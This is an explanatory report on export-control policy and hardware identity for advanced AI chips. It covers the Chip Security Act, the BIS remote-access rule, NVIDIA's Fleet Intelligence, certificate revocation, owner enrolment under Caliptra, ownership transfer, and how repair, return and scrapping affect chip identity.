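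The sponsors' case for the Chip Security Act starts with chip smuggling. Four Republicans and four Democrats introduced the House bill in May 2025 (U.S. Congress, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). When the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, the chairman, Brian Mast, argued that exporters need confidence that advanced chips will not reach the Chinese military (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). A July 2025 draft from the House Rules Committee adds an argument meant for exporters, that better detection of smuggling could allow more flexible controls and larger shipments to partner countries.

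The Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts NVIDIA among its members, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". A co-sponsor, Representative Bill Foster, later said that NVIDIA representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays this account from MIT Technology Review and notes that NVIDIA put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Even if Foster's account is accurate, it concerns location verification and does not show that NVIDIA could build a reliable off-switch, or that location checks would work against an operator who tries to defeat them.

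### The position in December 2026

Supporters of the Chip Security Act want to attach it to the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which Congress almost always passes. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the NDAA versions that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed by October. In November, the Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security bills still under consideration for the Senate's version. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) urged lawmakers to leave such additions out to avoid harming the AI chip industry. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott signalled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026).

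The Act would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced chips. The June version, printed by the House Rules Committee (2026) as a defence-bill amendment, would require "reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern. Under the March version, the mechanism may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic audits at the buyer's site qualify. Commerce could therefore accept a scheme that does not use cryptographic signatures from the chips.

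The verification and reporting clauses lead to a report to BIS, but they do not require anyone to revoke a certificate. Commerce might require on-chip licences later, as one of the "enhanced" mechanisms it would assess within two years. It could then take up to two more years to require any it judged appropriate. If the Act becomes law in December 2026, such a requirement might not come until the end of 2030.

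**The remote-access rule.** BIS has extended export controls to remote access, which does not involve moving the chip. American controls did not previously stop foreign data centres from renting computing power to Chinese companies. BIS had concluded in 2009 that cloud computing fell outside the export regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS (2026) announced the new rule on 15 November to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round limits on shipments.

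The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned customers.

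Revocation is poorly suited to enforcing this threshold. Suppose a data centre in Singapore has 5,000 H100s and rents 700 to Chinese companies, which keeps it below the limit. If it rents them 100 more, it exceeds the limit without moving any chip. No particular GPU puts it over the limit, and the GPUs serving Chinese customers may change every hour. It makes more sense for BIS to act against the company. Data centres that already provide this much computing power have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule does not appear to mention certificates or revocation.

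**NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence requirement.** On 30 November NVIDIA announced that non-US "neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out GPUs, must use its Fleet Intelligence monitoring service. The company gave no start date for the requirement. The service was optional when NVIDIA described it a year earlier. It covers more than 100,000 GPUs, a small fraction of those NVIDIA has sold. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that NVIDIA will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that BIS audits use the service's records.

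Fleet Intelligence checks device certificates, but only on NVIDIA's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. The operator installs a software agent on each server. NVIDIA says the agent collects measurements that the GPU signs "using on-device certificates based on NVIDIA root of trust" and sends them to the company's remote attestation service. That service compares them with the reference values and returns a pass or a fail, daily or on request. Fleet Intelligence monitors the older Hopper GPUs, including the H100, without attesting them, so it has no cryptographic proof of which H100 it is monitoring.

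NVIDIA's description of Fleet Intelligence does not mention revocation, but its attestation service normally checks certificate status, so a Blackwell GPU with a revoked certificate should fail attestation. The failure would appear on a dashboard, but the GPU would keep working because the Fleet Intelligence agent only reads data and cannot change the GPU's settings. An operator could also choose not to enroll a smuggled server. Fleet Intelligence can show that enrolled GPUs are genuine, but NVIDIA needs sales records or an inspection to notice one that was never enrolled.

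NVIDIA does not appear to have announced that it will revoke the certificates of diverted chips. Its stated plans rely on monitoring, inspections and control over its own sales.

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang acknowledged to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that people are smuggling computers with NVIDIA chips into China, and presented Fleet Intelligence as a way to detect and prevent it. In his opening statement, Scott also raised concerns about third-country intermediaries and remote access (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Neither a location report nor a certificate can expose a Chinese customer who rents a lawfully installed GPU in Singapore.

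### Mistaken revocation, later buyers and appeal

Because diverted chips are a minority, even a fairly accurate test can flag more legitimate chips than diverted ones. Suppose a million GPUs are abroad, smugglers have diverted 20,000 of them, and the issuer revokes any GPU that has not reported for 30 days. Suppose this catches 90 per cent of the diverted GPUs, but 3 per cent of the legitimate ones also fail to report because of faults, storage or network changes. The issuer would revoke 18,000 diverted GPUs and 29,400 legitimate ones, so 62 per cent of the revocations would be mistakes.

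These mistakes would also hurt honest companies more than smugglers. A smuggler with a private cluster would not notice, whereas an honest cloud company serving hospitals and banks would lose business the same day. Honest companies in the regions under suspicion already face extra burdens. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a Malaysian hub, told Martin that customers who had passed background checks now face "an entirely new layer of compliance". He supported safeguards against bad actors but worried about "vilifying an entire region".

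A temporary hold would be a better first step than permanent revocation. The CA could tell the last known owner the reason for the hold and set a date for a final decision. An honest owner could answer the charge with strong evidence, because the GPU's private key still works during the hold. An inspector could visit and challenge the GPU offline, and a correct response would show that the chip is where the owner said it was.

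Permanent revocation is also easier to repair after a diversion than after a key theft. Nobody has copied the key, so the CA can certify the same key again once it has corrected the error. The practical difficulty with an H100 is that the GPU supplies its own device identity certificate, so NVIDIA would need a way to put the new certificate on the chip or deliver it to verifiers separately.

Someone other than NVIDIA should decide contested cases. With Congress investigating its sales, the company has a strong reason to revoke when in doubt, and it may not want to admit that an earlier sale went wrong. An official reviewer could see secret evidence that NVIDIA could not show the owner. But official review would take staff, and the Congressional Budget Office did not expect the Chip Security Act to need many. Its estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), put the spending Congress would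 have to approve at $12 million through 2031. NVIDIA does not appear to have published any procedure for contesting the revocation of a GPU's certificate.

Later buyers present a harder problem. A smuggler can sell chips to a dealer, who sells them to a university that has never heard of the original order. The remote-access rule can apply to people who took no part in the original sale, as Morrison Foerster points out, but only when the person transferring the chips knows about the forbidden use. Revocation affects whoever holds the chip, regardless of what they knew.

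A buyer can check the chip's status before paying and keep the signed response as evidence of due diligence. But if a smuggler sells the chip before anyone revokes its certificate, the chip can still pass the check, and the buyer can bear the loss when the certificate is later revoked.

Reinstating certificates would protect innocent buyers, but smugglers could exploit this by selling chips to their own front companies. The reviewer could therefore require evidence that the buyer checked the chip and paid an ordinary price, as well as an inspection that finds the chip in a permitted country. A front company in China might forge the invoice, but it could not pass the inspection without moving the chip out of China.

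## Certificates issued by the owner, and change of owner

The maker's certificate shows only that a chip is genuine. An operator with thousands of chips also needs to know which ones it has inspected and admitted to its data centres, and it can record this by running its own CA and signing a certificate for each of those chips. If a chip is later sold, it may still hold certificates and locks that the seller installed. The buyer then has to replace the certificates and take over the locks, usually with the seller's help.

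### The maker's identity and the owner's

The usual names for the two identities come from IEEE standard 802.1AR (IEEE, 2018). The supplier creates the initial device identifier, or IDevID, before delivering the device. The customer creates a locally significant device identifier, or LDevID, typically when it first connects the device to its network. Each consists of a private key, a certificate for that key and the chain above that certificate. The IDevID is valid for a very long time so that it doesn't limit the life of the device, whereas a customer can delete an LDevID and create another. The H100's device identity certificate serves the same purpose as an IDevID.

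An LDevID can have a new private key or reuse the IDevID's factory key. Reuse is simpler, but anyone who has copied the factory key can then impersonate the chip under both certificates. With a new key, the owner depends on the factory key only during enrolment, when the owner first checks and certifies the chip. *Device Identity*, an OPC Foundation standard for industrial equipment, likewise allows long-lived certificates to authenticate a device only while its new owner is setting it up.

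### Why an operator would sign its own certificates

The Open Compute Project's draft on device identity provisioning gives several reasons for operators to certify devices themselves, including convenience. A server may contain an AMD processor, NVIDIA GPUs and another company's network card, each with its own root certificate. If the operator certifies all of them, its verifiers need only the operator's root to check the devices' identities, although they still need each maker's reference values to judge the firmware.

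Operators also issue their own certificates to limit how long they have to trust the maker's CA. Suppose an operator enrols 10,000 chips in January, and in June a thief steals one of the maker's factory CA keys and starts certifying chips that don't exist. A verifier that relies on the maker's root will accept the fakes, but one that relies on the operator's root will reject them, because the operator never certified them, and will still accept the 10,000 real chips. The operator needed the maker's CA to be sound only in January. If the theft had already happened by then, the operator might have enrolled fakes itself, and it faces the same risk with every new delivery.

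An owner can also choose which of a chip's keys to certify. A tenant who wants to approve each firmware version would choose a key that changes with the firmware. An operator that updates its fleet every month would probably prefer a key that survives updates, to avoid enrolling every chip again. The draft allows a chip to hold certificates from several owners at once, and each verifier requests the one it trusts.

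### Enrolling a chip

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that chip makers can build into processors, accelerators and drives. Its documentation, CHIPS Alliance's *In-field Provisioning and Management of SPDM Certificate Slots*, gives a working procedure based on the draft. The chip stores its certificates in numbered slots. Slot 0 holds the maker's certificate and is read-only, slot 2 is for the owner and slot 3 is for a tenant.

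1. The owner attests the chip with the maker's certificate in slot 0.
2. The owner picks one of the chip's key pairs, such as the LDevID, and asks for a certificate request. The message includes a fresh nonce.
3. The chip writes a request containing the public key. It places the request in an envelope with the nonce and a list of what went into deriving the key, such as firmware or owner-supplied fuses.
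4. The chip signs the envelope with an attestation key that already has a certificate chain to the maker's root.
5. The owner checks the envelope's signature, chain and nonce. If they are correct, the owner's CA signs a certificate for the new key.
6. The owner sends the certificate to the chip, which stores it in slot 2. From then on, the owner's verifiers ask for slot 2.

The envelope is the draft's main addition. SPDM already had a command for requesting certificates, but the chip's answer is signed only with the key to be certified. That signature proves that someone holds the private key, but not that the key is inside a chip. An attacker on the data centre's management network could replace the answer with a request for a key made on a laptop. Its signature would be valid, and the owner's CA would certify the laptop as an accelerator. The attacker can't forge the envelope without an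 attestation key from a genuine chip. Some chips cannot sign a request with the LDevID key, so the draft lets them fill that signature with zeroes and rely on the envelope alone.

An envelope could come from a genuine chip that is not the one the owner was supposed to receive. IEEE describes how an owner can compare the device type and serial number with the supplier's information to confirm that the supplier shipped this device to this customer and that nobody diverted it.

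The sixth step also needs protection. CHIPS Alliance warns that an attacker who could write to the slots might install a false certificate, block the rightful owner's slot, or wear out the chip's memory by writing to it repeatedly. Caliptra therefore accepts a certificate only from a party that holds the credential for that slot. Its developers considered a simpler method, in which the owner would install certificates in a secure room and then lock the chip against changes. They rejected it partly because every resale would need a special way to unlock the chip.

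### Secrets that the factory never knew

The envelope offers no protection against someone who copied the chip's factory secret before delivery. Such a thief can compute the IDevID's private key, create a false set of lower keys and sign a convincing envelope. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the main specification, answers this with field entropy, a random value that the owner has the chip burn into fuses after it arrives. Caliptra derives the LDevID key from both values:

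LDevID key = *f*(factory secret, field entropy).

After the next restart the chip has a new LDevID. The thief knows the first input but not the second. If the owner fills one of the two fuse slots, the second input is at least 16 bytes long, and guessing it could take up to 2^128 attempts.

The danger is greatest during enrolment, when the owner has no record of the new LDevID and the thief can offer a forged one. CHIPS Alliance says that the owner must not rely on the IDevID's signature alone at this point, and that the procedure must withstand a remote attacker who intercepts messages. An owner could, for example, enrol the chip over a direct cable in a locked room. After registering the LDevID, the owner should refuse any other LDevID for that chip, even one with a valid signature from the IDevID, because the thief could otherwise offer a forged one later.

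Owners also have to keep their own list of accepted LDevIDs, because Caliptra has no general service that reports whether an LDevID certificate is still good. To withdraw an LDevID, owners delete it from the list or revoke a CA further up the chain.

Each chip has only two 16-byte fuse slots, and nobody can erase a slot once it is full. CHIPS Alliance designed the feature mainly for people who buy new parts and does not expect a second-hand buyer to find a slot free. The chip works with both slots full or both empty, but if both are empty, the LDevID gives no protection against a thief who has the factory secret.

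### NVIDIA's refusal and the unfinished draft

NVIDIA rules out owner-issued certificates for the external roots of trust in its Blackwell switch trays, stating that "non-NVIDIA provided attestation certificates are not supported." The documentation gives no reason, but a single chain is easier to support and stops an intruder from loading a misleading certificate. The statement doesn't establish whether NVIDIA's GPUs allow owner-issued certificates.

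An operator can partly work around the refusal. Anyone can sign a certificate for a public key, and the Open Compute Project notes that owner certificates can reach verifiers without passing through the device. The operator could enrol each component, keep the owner certificates in a database and write a verifier that looks them up. The operator would then have one root for its whole fleet and would need NVIDIA's CA only at enrolment. But each component would still use its factory private key, so a thief with a copy could impersonate the component to the operator as well.

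The draft's contributors include an NVIDIA engineer and engineers from AMD, Google and Broadcom, so later products may be more open. The draft is incomplete. Its sections on discovering a chip's key pairs and on confidential computing are empty, and the sections on storing a certificate and selecting it during attestation have one sentence each. *Device Identity Provisioning* (2025), a proposal from the AMD engineer who posts as fdamato, would fill in the provisioning procedure, but reviewers were still debating it in January 2026.

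The draft also puts revocation out of scope, so each operator has to devise its own way to revoke the certificates of chips it sells.

### Two ways to hand over control

An owner also wants to decide which firmware a chip will run. The Open Compute Project's Device Ownership Transfer specification, written by Hillier and Zhang of NVIDIA, describes how to pass on that control. The owner installs a public key, and the chip then runs only firmware that has the owner's signature and any signature the maker requires. The owner can lock this setting with a second key pair, and the chip then accepts only changes signed with that pair's private key.

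To release the chip, the owner requests a challenge from it, signs the challenge with the lock key and sends it back. The chip erases the lock, and it loses the firmware key at the next power cycle. This leaves it in a neutral state where only the maker's signatures count, and the next party to install a key becomes the owner. The seller doesn't need to know who that will be. Hillier and Zhang chose this over a direct handover because authorising every transfer between named parties would heavily burden companies with very large fleets. However, a thief who intercepts the chip in transit can claim it first.

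CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer* describes how Caliptra 2.x does this without secure storage. The chip keeps the owner's keys in ordinary flash memory and adds a keyed hash, so that it can detect any change:

sealing key = KDF(chip's root key, fuse count)

tag = HMAC(sealing key, owner's keys).

A key derivation function (KDF) derives one key from another. Each lock or unlock burns one fuse, which raises the count by one. If the first owner locks a new chip, the count goes from 0 to 1. Unlocking the chip for sale raises the count to 2, and the buyer's lock raises it to 3. A backup of the first owner's record carries a tag for count 1, so the chip will reject it.

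The 128 fuses allow 64 cycles of locking and unlocking, because each change uses one fuse. The documentation's example gives 128 cycles, which doesn't fit that rule. Either figure is more than enough for an accelerator that changes hands two or three times. Buyers are far more likely to run out of the two field entropy slots.

FIDO Device Onboard instead names the buyer in advance. It uses an ownership voucher, a digital document to which each owner adds the next owner's public key and a signature. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Device Onboard Specification* (2026) describes resale in these steps.

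1. The buyer gives the seller a public key, and the seller signs the voucher over to it.
2. The seller wipes the device, switches its onboarding software back on and ships it.
3. The device follows the voucher's signatures from a key that it already trusts to the buyer's key, and the buyer proves possession of the matching private key.
4. The buyer replaces all the credentials in the device except its permanent device key and a description of the device. The device returns a value from which the buyer can make a new voucher for the next sale.

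A thief who intercepts the device can't complete the third step. The drawback is that every sale requires the seller's signature. A device may also support only a limited number of transfers, since each can use up memory that can be written only once, and an owner can permanently turn the feature off. OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, from another open-source chip project, guards against failed handovers by keeping the previous owner's keys active until the new owner's code has started successfully.

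Both mechanisms are recent. The FIDO Alliance published version 2.0 of its protocol as a Proposed Standard on 2 April 2026. The protocol was originally for connected devices such as sensors, but the new version is meant for any device that needs to join a computing platform. CHIPS Alliance lists ownership transfer among the features of Caliptra 2.1, but the work is unfinished. For example, the reference start-up code stores the hash of the maker's recovery key in a different byte order from the documented one, and the developers have left the fix for a separate change.

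### Illustration: a cloud operator sells 800 accelerators

Suppose a cloud operator sells 800 accelerators with Caliptra 2.x to a university. The operator has filled one of the two fuse slots in each chip, stored its own certificate and a tenant's, and locked the chip to firmware signed by the operator. The operator must do four things before shipping the accelerators.

1. It erases customers' data and secrets, and removes both certificates.
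2. It removes the credential that lets it write to the owner's certificate slot.
3. It signs an unlock challenge for each chip and cycles the power.
4. It deletes the 800 LDevIDs from its list of accepted chips.

The fourth job is easy to forget because it changes nothing on the chips. The fuses still hold the operator's random value, so each chip keeps the same LDevID key. Anyone with a saved copy of the old certificate could present a sold chip as part of the operator's fleet.

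The third job involves a trade-off between speed and security. In Hillier and Zhang's scheme, an owner locking a chip chooses whether the unlock challenge will be a random number, an identifier unique to the chip or a fixed value. With random numbers, each of the 800 chips needs its own signature. With a fixed value, one signature could unlock all 800, but anyone who copied that signature could also unlock every chip that the operator had kept and locked in the same way.

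When the chips arrive, the university attests each one with the maker's certificate, checks for revocation and confirms that nobody claimed the chip in transit. It installs its own firmware key and locks it. If the chip still permits it, the university then fills the second fuse slot and enrols the resulting LDevID with its own CA. The maker only answers the revocation query.

| Item | After the sale |
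|---|---|
| Customers' data and secrets | The seller erases them |
| Owner's and tenant's certificates | The seller removes them, and the buyer adds its own |
| Firmware key and lock | The seller releases them, and the buyer installs its own |
| Factory secret, IDevID key and maker's certificate | They stay for the life of the chip |
| Field entropy in the first fuse slot | It stays for the life of the chip |
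| Count of ownership fuses | It stays and can only rise |

If the operator had filled both fuse slots, the university could still certify the existing LDevID key, but it would be relying on values that the operator chose. Impersonating a chip would require both those values and the factory secret, so the risk is small unless the operator works with someone who has stolen that secret.

An H100 would need much less work, because the owner supplies no part of its identity in NVIDIA's scheme. The university would verify it as the operator did, but would remain exposed to any copy of the key made before the sale.

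### What the buyer can check about the past

The university can establish that a chip is genuine, that the maker has not revoked it, what firmware it runs and whether anyone currently owns it. Hillier and Zhang's status command returns the current state and the hashes of installed keys, but not a list of earlier owners.

As the seller, the operator can supply some of the chip's history by handing over its old LDevID certificate. The university can then challenge the chip to confirm that it holds the matching key, which shows that the operator's CA once certified this chip. The university has to do this before it fills the second fuse slot, because the chip permanently loses the old key when the fuses change.

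Intel has proposed a more direct record for its servers. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, define a signed statement that a particular server belongs to a named owner. A buyer could ask for it before paying and check that it names the seller. Someone other than the owner may sign it, so the buyer also has to decide whether to trust the signer. Nobody can revoke an individual statement, and Intel's tool makes each one valid for five years by default. Bronk and colleagues therefore recommend an SGX Factory Reset when a server changes owner, which gives the server a new identity that the old statement doesn't match. The proposal is still an Internet-Draft, dated July 2026, though Intel has released open-source tools for creating and checking the statements.

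Chips built to order can ship without the maker's certificate. In *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem*, Trippel, Munjal and colleagues describe a case where a vendor builds chips for one customer and ships them with a factory secret but no IDevID certificate. The customer signs the certificate when the chips arrive. If the customer resells the chips, the buyer has to rely on the seller's CA to prove they are genuine.

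To trace where a chip has been, the university would need the maker's shipping records for the first sale and invoices for the rest.

### Sellers who refuse or go bankrupt

If a seller takes the money and never unlocks the chip, the buyer can still prove that the chip is genuine but can run only the seller's firmware on it. Under Device Ownership Transfer, the remedy is for the maker to override the lock. The chip produces a random challenge, the maker signs it with a recovery key, and the chip discards the owner's keys and returns to its neutral state. Hillier and Zhang intended this for repairs and for owners who lose their lock keys. A maker that used it in a sales dispute would have to decide whether the applicant was a cheated buyer or a thief, since either would have the chip without the lock key.

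The override may also be unavailable. The specification allows makers to let owners disable it when they lock a chip, and Caliptra disables it permanently if the maker never stored a recovery key's hash in the fuses. In either case, losing the lock key leaves the chip tied to its old firmware. Buyers should therefore ask for the chip's ownership status before paying, or have a third party hold the money until the chip reports that it has no owner.

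A bankrupt operator may be unable to release its chips even if it wants to. A liquidator may have wiped the security module that held the lock key, and the staff who knew the procedure may have left. CHIPS Alliance suggests that owners consider key escrow, in which another party keeps a copy of the key for emergencies. Without escrow, the administrator should unlock the chips before switching off the systems that hold the keys. If those systems go to auction with the key still inside, the winning bidder gains control of every chip still locked with it.

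Under FIDO Device Onboard, a device is harder to transfer if the seller goes bankrupt, because only the seller can sign the voucher over to the buyer. Without that signature, the device would need a reset and a new voucher, which are not part of the normal resale procedure.

The bankrupt company's certificates usually matter less, since the buyer has no reason to set up its verifiers to trust that company's root. The exception is chips built to order, if the bankrupt company signed their only IDevID certificates. The signatures would still verify, but there might be nobody left to revoke a certificate if the chip's key leaked.

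## Repair, return, refurbishment and scrapping

A server can come back from repair with the same serial number on its case but different chips inside. Certificates identify chips, so anyone who keeps records of accelerators has to decide which part counts as the accelerator. For an H100, the natural choice is the GPU die, the silicon that does the computing, because NVIDIA burns the device identity key into fuses there and the key therefore moves with the die.

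### A server with a new baseboard and one new GPU

In large servers, H100 GPUs are modules that plug into a baseboard, a circuit board that connects eight of them. Lenovo's *Remove the H100/H200 GPU baseboard* tells the technician to remove all the GPU modules before lifting out the baseboard. If the baseboard and one GPU have failed, the technician can then fit the seven working modules and one new module to the replacement board. Dell likewise treats an H100 GPU and its heatsink as one replaceable part.

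| Part | Identity after the repair |
|---|---|
| Seven working GPUs | The same, because the keys are in the dies |
| Failed GPU | Leaves with its module; its certificate stays valid unless NVIDIA revokes it |
| Replacement GPU | A different key and certificate |
| NVSwitch chips on the baseboard | Different, because they come with the new board |
| External root-of-trust chip, if present | Depends on which board carries it |
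| TPM on the motherboard | The same |
| Network cards | The same |

The external root of trust is a separate controller. Gu and colleagues report that it helps authenticate the first firmware in the GPU's start-up sequence. If the controller is on the baseboard, it goes back to the manufacturer with the board.

For the older A100, however, Dell supplies the replacement baseboard with eight new GPUs already attached and tells technicians not to remove any GPUs from the old one. When a faulty baseboard is replaced, eight GPUs therefore leave the building, even if all of them still work.

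A record tied to the wrong part soon becomes misleading. Suppose an export register lists GPUs under their baseboard's serial number. If the manufacturer repairs the old H100 baseboard and fits it in another customer's server, the register will place the first customer's GPUs at the second customer's address. If the register uses the server's TPM instead, someone could remove all eight GPUs and the entry would still match. NVIDIA also lists the TPM, along with network cards but not GPUs, among the parts that customers can replace in its DGX H100 servers. After a routine TPM replacement, the register would show an old server as a new one.

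A register of GPU certificates avoids these errors but still needs updating. If 3 per cent of the 12,000 GPUs that the company in the earlier example can present for inspection fail and need replacing each year, inspectors who return after a year will find 360 new certificates in place of ones they had recorded. A company that had smuggled out 360 GPUs and bought others to fill the gaps could claim that the missing ones had been replaced during repairs. The register therefore needs an entry for each repair, giving the certificates of the old and new modules and the destination of the old one. NVIDIA is well placed to keep such entries for DGX servers, because it requires customers to request a return number and to use only the replacements it supplies.

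### A repair that changes the measurements

Some repairs change a GPU's attestation report without changing its identity. On certain Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA can permanently disable faulty memory channels by programming fuses during the diagnostics that precede a return, so the customer can keep using the GPU instead of sending it back.

The repair alters measurements that the verifier checks, and drivers before version 550.127.05 do not recognise the change as legitimate. A genuine, properly repaired GPU can therefore fail attestation with a measurement mismatch, the same kind of error that malicious firmware would cause. NVIDIA says these failures are not a security vulnerability and recommends updating the driver. Customers who cannot update immediately have to confirm that a particular GPU has had the repair, because a dishonest operator could falsely blame the repair for a mismatch.

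### Replacing a processor in an Intel server

Intel has documented a full procedure for re-enrolment after a repair. Intel needs this procedure because the processors in a multi-processor server attest as a single platform with shared keys. Intel's *SGX Multi-Package Attestation Components* explains that each processor encrypts the shared keys with its own hardware key. The server's start-up firmware, the BIOS, stores the encrypted copies, which Intel calls key blobs. A replacement processor has no key blob for this server, so it has to join the platform as follows.

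1. The BIOS finds that a key blob is missing. It starts the server with SGX turned off and writes a request that identifies the new processor.
2. Software on the server sends the request to Intel's registration service.
3. Intel checks that it has certified the processor, that it has not revoked that certificate and that the processor is consistent with the rest of the platform. It then signs a "platform membership certificate" containing the processor's public key.
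4. The server restarts, and the BIOS passes the new certificate and the existing key blobs to the processors' microcode.
5. The microcode uses the public key to check a signature from the new processor. If the signature is valid, the new processor receives the platform keys and a key blob of its own.

The request in the first step is unsigned because the BIOS cannot access the processor's private key. An attacker could send Intel a request that names somebody else's processor, but would gain nothing from the answer, since the last step requires a signature from that processor.

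The platform keeps its keys, and therefore its identity, when a processor is replaced, removed or moved to another socket. So an owner could replace both processors in a two-processor server, one at a time, without changing the server's identity. Somebody tracking only the platform identity would miss both replacements, which tracking the individual processors would reveal.

This continuity saves work, but since removing a processor doesn't change the platform keys, the old part might be able to start under the old identity in another machine if someone had also copied its key blob. Intel's guide does not discuss this possibility. A cautious owner can perform an SGX factory reset after the repair, which deletes the key blobs and makes the processors generate new random keys. The owner can then register the server again and tell verifiers to reject its old identity.

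Owners can also set the BIOS to create a new platform whenever it detects a new processor. This may suit sites without internet access, because a new platform can start SGX immediately and register later, while a processor that joins an existing platform cannot use SGX until Intel responds. The new platform cannot attest to anyone outside until it registers.

GPUs don't need such a procedure because each one attests under its own key. An operator with its own CA would enrol a replacement H100 the same way as a newly bought one.

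### Why returned chips need to be opened

To find some faults, engineers have to halt the chip's processors, read its registers and memory, and run test patterns through its circuits. A thief with the same access could read secret keys or change the code, so chip designers make debug access depend on a lifecycle state, which the hardware records in fuses.

OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* defines the life cycle states of its open-source root-of-trust chip. One of them is RMA, which stands for "return material authorization", the usual term for sending a part back to its maker.

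| State | Use | Debug access | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAW | Blank chip | None | Testing, SCRAP |
| TEST_UNLOCKED | Factory tests | Full | TEST_LOCKED, DEV, PROD, PROD_END, RMA, SCRAP |
| TEST_LOCKED | Protection in transit | None | Testing, DEV, PROD, PROD_END, SCRAP |
| DEV | Software development | Processor debugging, but not factory tests | RMA, SCRAP |
| PROD | Normal use | None | RMA, SCRAP |
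| PROD_END | Normal use | None | SCRAP |
| RMA | Failure analysis | Full | SCRAP |
| SCRAP | End of life | None | None |

To move a chip from PROD to RMA, the maker needs a secret token unique to that chip, so a leaked token exposes only one chip. The hardware then erases everything the owner stored in the chip's flash memory and completes the move only after verifying the erasure. If a chip is too damaged to finish the erasure, it presumably can't enter RMA, and engineers won't get full access to it.

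OpenTitan mixes the lifecycle state into key derivation, so a chip has different keys in RMA from those it had in PROD. Otherwise, the chip could still derive the owner's keys after its flash memory was erased, and a dishonest maker could put a customer's chip into RMA, open the debug port and impersonate the customer.

A chip cannot go back from RMA to PROD because nobody can restore a burned fuse. Even if the change were reversible, the chip would be hard to trust, because an engineer with full access could have altered it in ways a later owner could not detect. After a full analysis, the customer must therefore receive a different chip with a different identity.

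Owners who do not want the maker to have this power can ask for chips in the PROD_END state, which can never enter RMA, but they give up full failure analysis. No one can block the move to SCRAP, which needs neither a token nor the owner's consent. A scrapped chip no longer works except for a port that reports its state, so an auditor can confirm that a particular chip is out of use.

### Debugging a chip without ending its life

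Caliptra has similar states, but CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* also describes a temporary debug mode for chips in production. OpenTitan rejected such a mode as too dangerous because an outsider with debug access could take over the chip without its processor detecting it. Caliptra opens the debug port only to someone who can sign with an authorised key, and it supports up to eight levels of access.

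According to CHIPS Alliance, before the debug port opens, the hardware clears the chip's secrets and replaces the unique device secret with a well-known debug value. Anyone can derive keys from that value, so those keys cannot prove the chip's identity, and the chip cannot sign with its real identity during debugging. A full restart closes the port and restores the real secret from the fuses. One goal in NCC Group's (2023) security review of Caliptra was that certificates created under debug should not lead back to the identity the vendor certified.

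Engineers can diagnose many faults this way and return the same chip to its owner. Caliptra's RMA state also opens the test circuits of the security subsystem, which CHIPS Alliance counts as the end of the chip's working life. A chip can move to Scrap from any state without a token, and the hardware then erases the secrets in its fuses.

CHIPS Alliance warns that field entropy, the random value an owner burns into a new chip, gives no protection against someone who obtains the fuse data afterwards, for example while the chip is away for repair. An owner who sends a chip back should therefore remove its LDevID from the list of accepted devices. If the chip returns with both fuse slots full, the owner cannot give it a new secret.

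Commercial chips use similar states. Nordic Semiconductor's *nRF54H20 SoC lifecycle states* describes an ANALYSIS state for returned parts. Entering it erases the device's stored assets. The H100 may work differently from all of these designs.

### What NVIDIA, AMD and Intel publish

NVIDIA does not appear to have published any rule on the certificates of returned, refurbished or scrapped GPUs. It advises customers to replace a GPU if its measurements still fail to match in production mode with supported software, but its troubleshooting guide does not explain what happens to the returned GPU's certificate. If NVIDIA refurbishes and resells that GPU with the same certificate, the next buyer cannot tell from the certificate that the GPU is second-hand.

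Intel's registration guide covers reuse but not scrapping. The same processors can form a new platform any number of times, with new keys each time, which Intel describes as useful for recycling machines. Intel will not register a revoked processor, but the guide does not list return or scrapping as a reason for revocation.

It is unclear how AMD handles scrapped processors. AMD issues VCEK certificates on request, so the holder of a scrapped processor that still works could obtain new certificates for it unless AMD keeps a list of scrapped processors' identifiers and refuses requests for them.

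### Scrapped parts that somebody sells

A recycler could certify that it destroyed 100 faulty H100s but repair and sell 20 of them. Those 20 GPUs would still have their keys and valid certificates, so they would pass a buyer's checks.

NVIDIA could prevent this by revoking all 100 certificates when the owner scraps the GPUs. X.509 has a reason code for this, "cessationOfOperation", which makes clear that nobody has stolen the keys. The owner would have to supply the certificates' serial numbers, and should record them while the GPUs still work, because a dead GPU cannot answer a challenge. Revocation would also help with detection, because a query to NVIDIA's status service about a supposedly scrapped GPU would show that someone had kept it.

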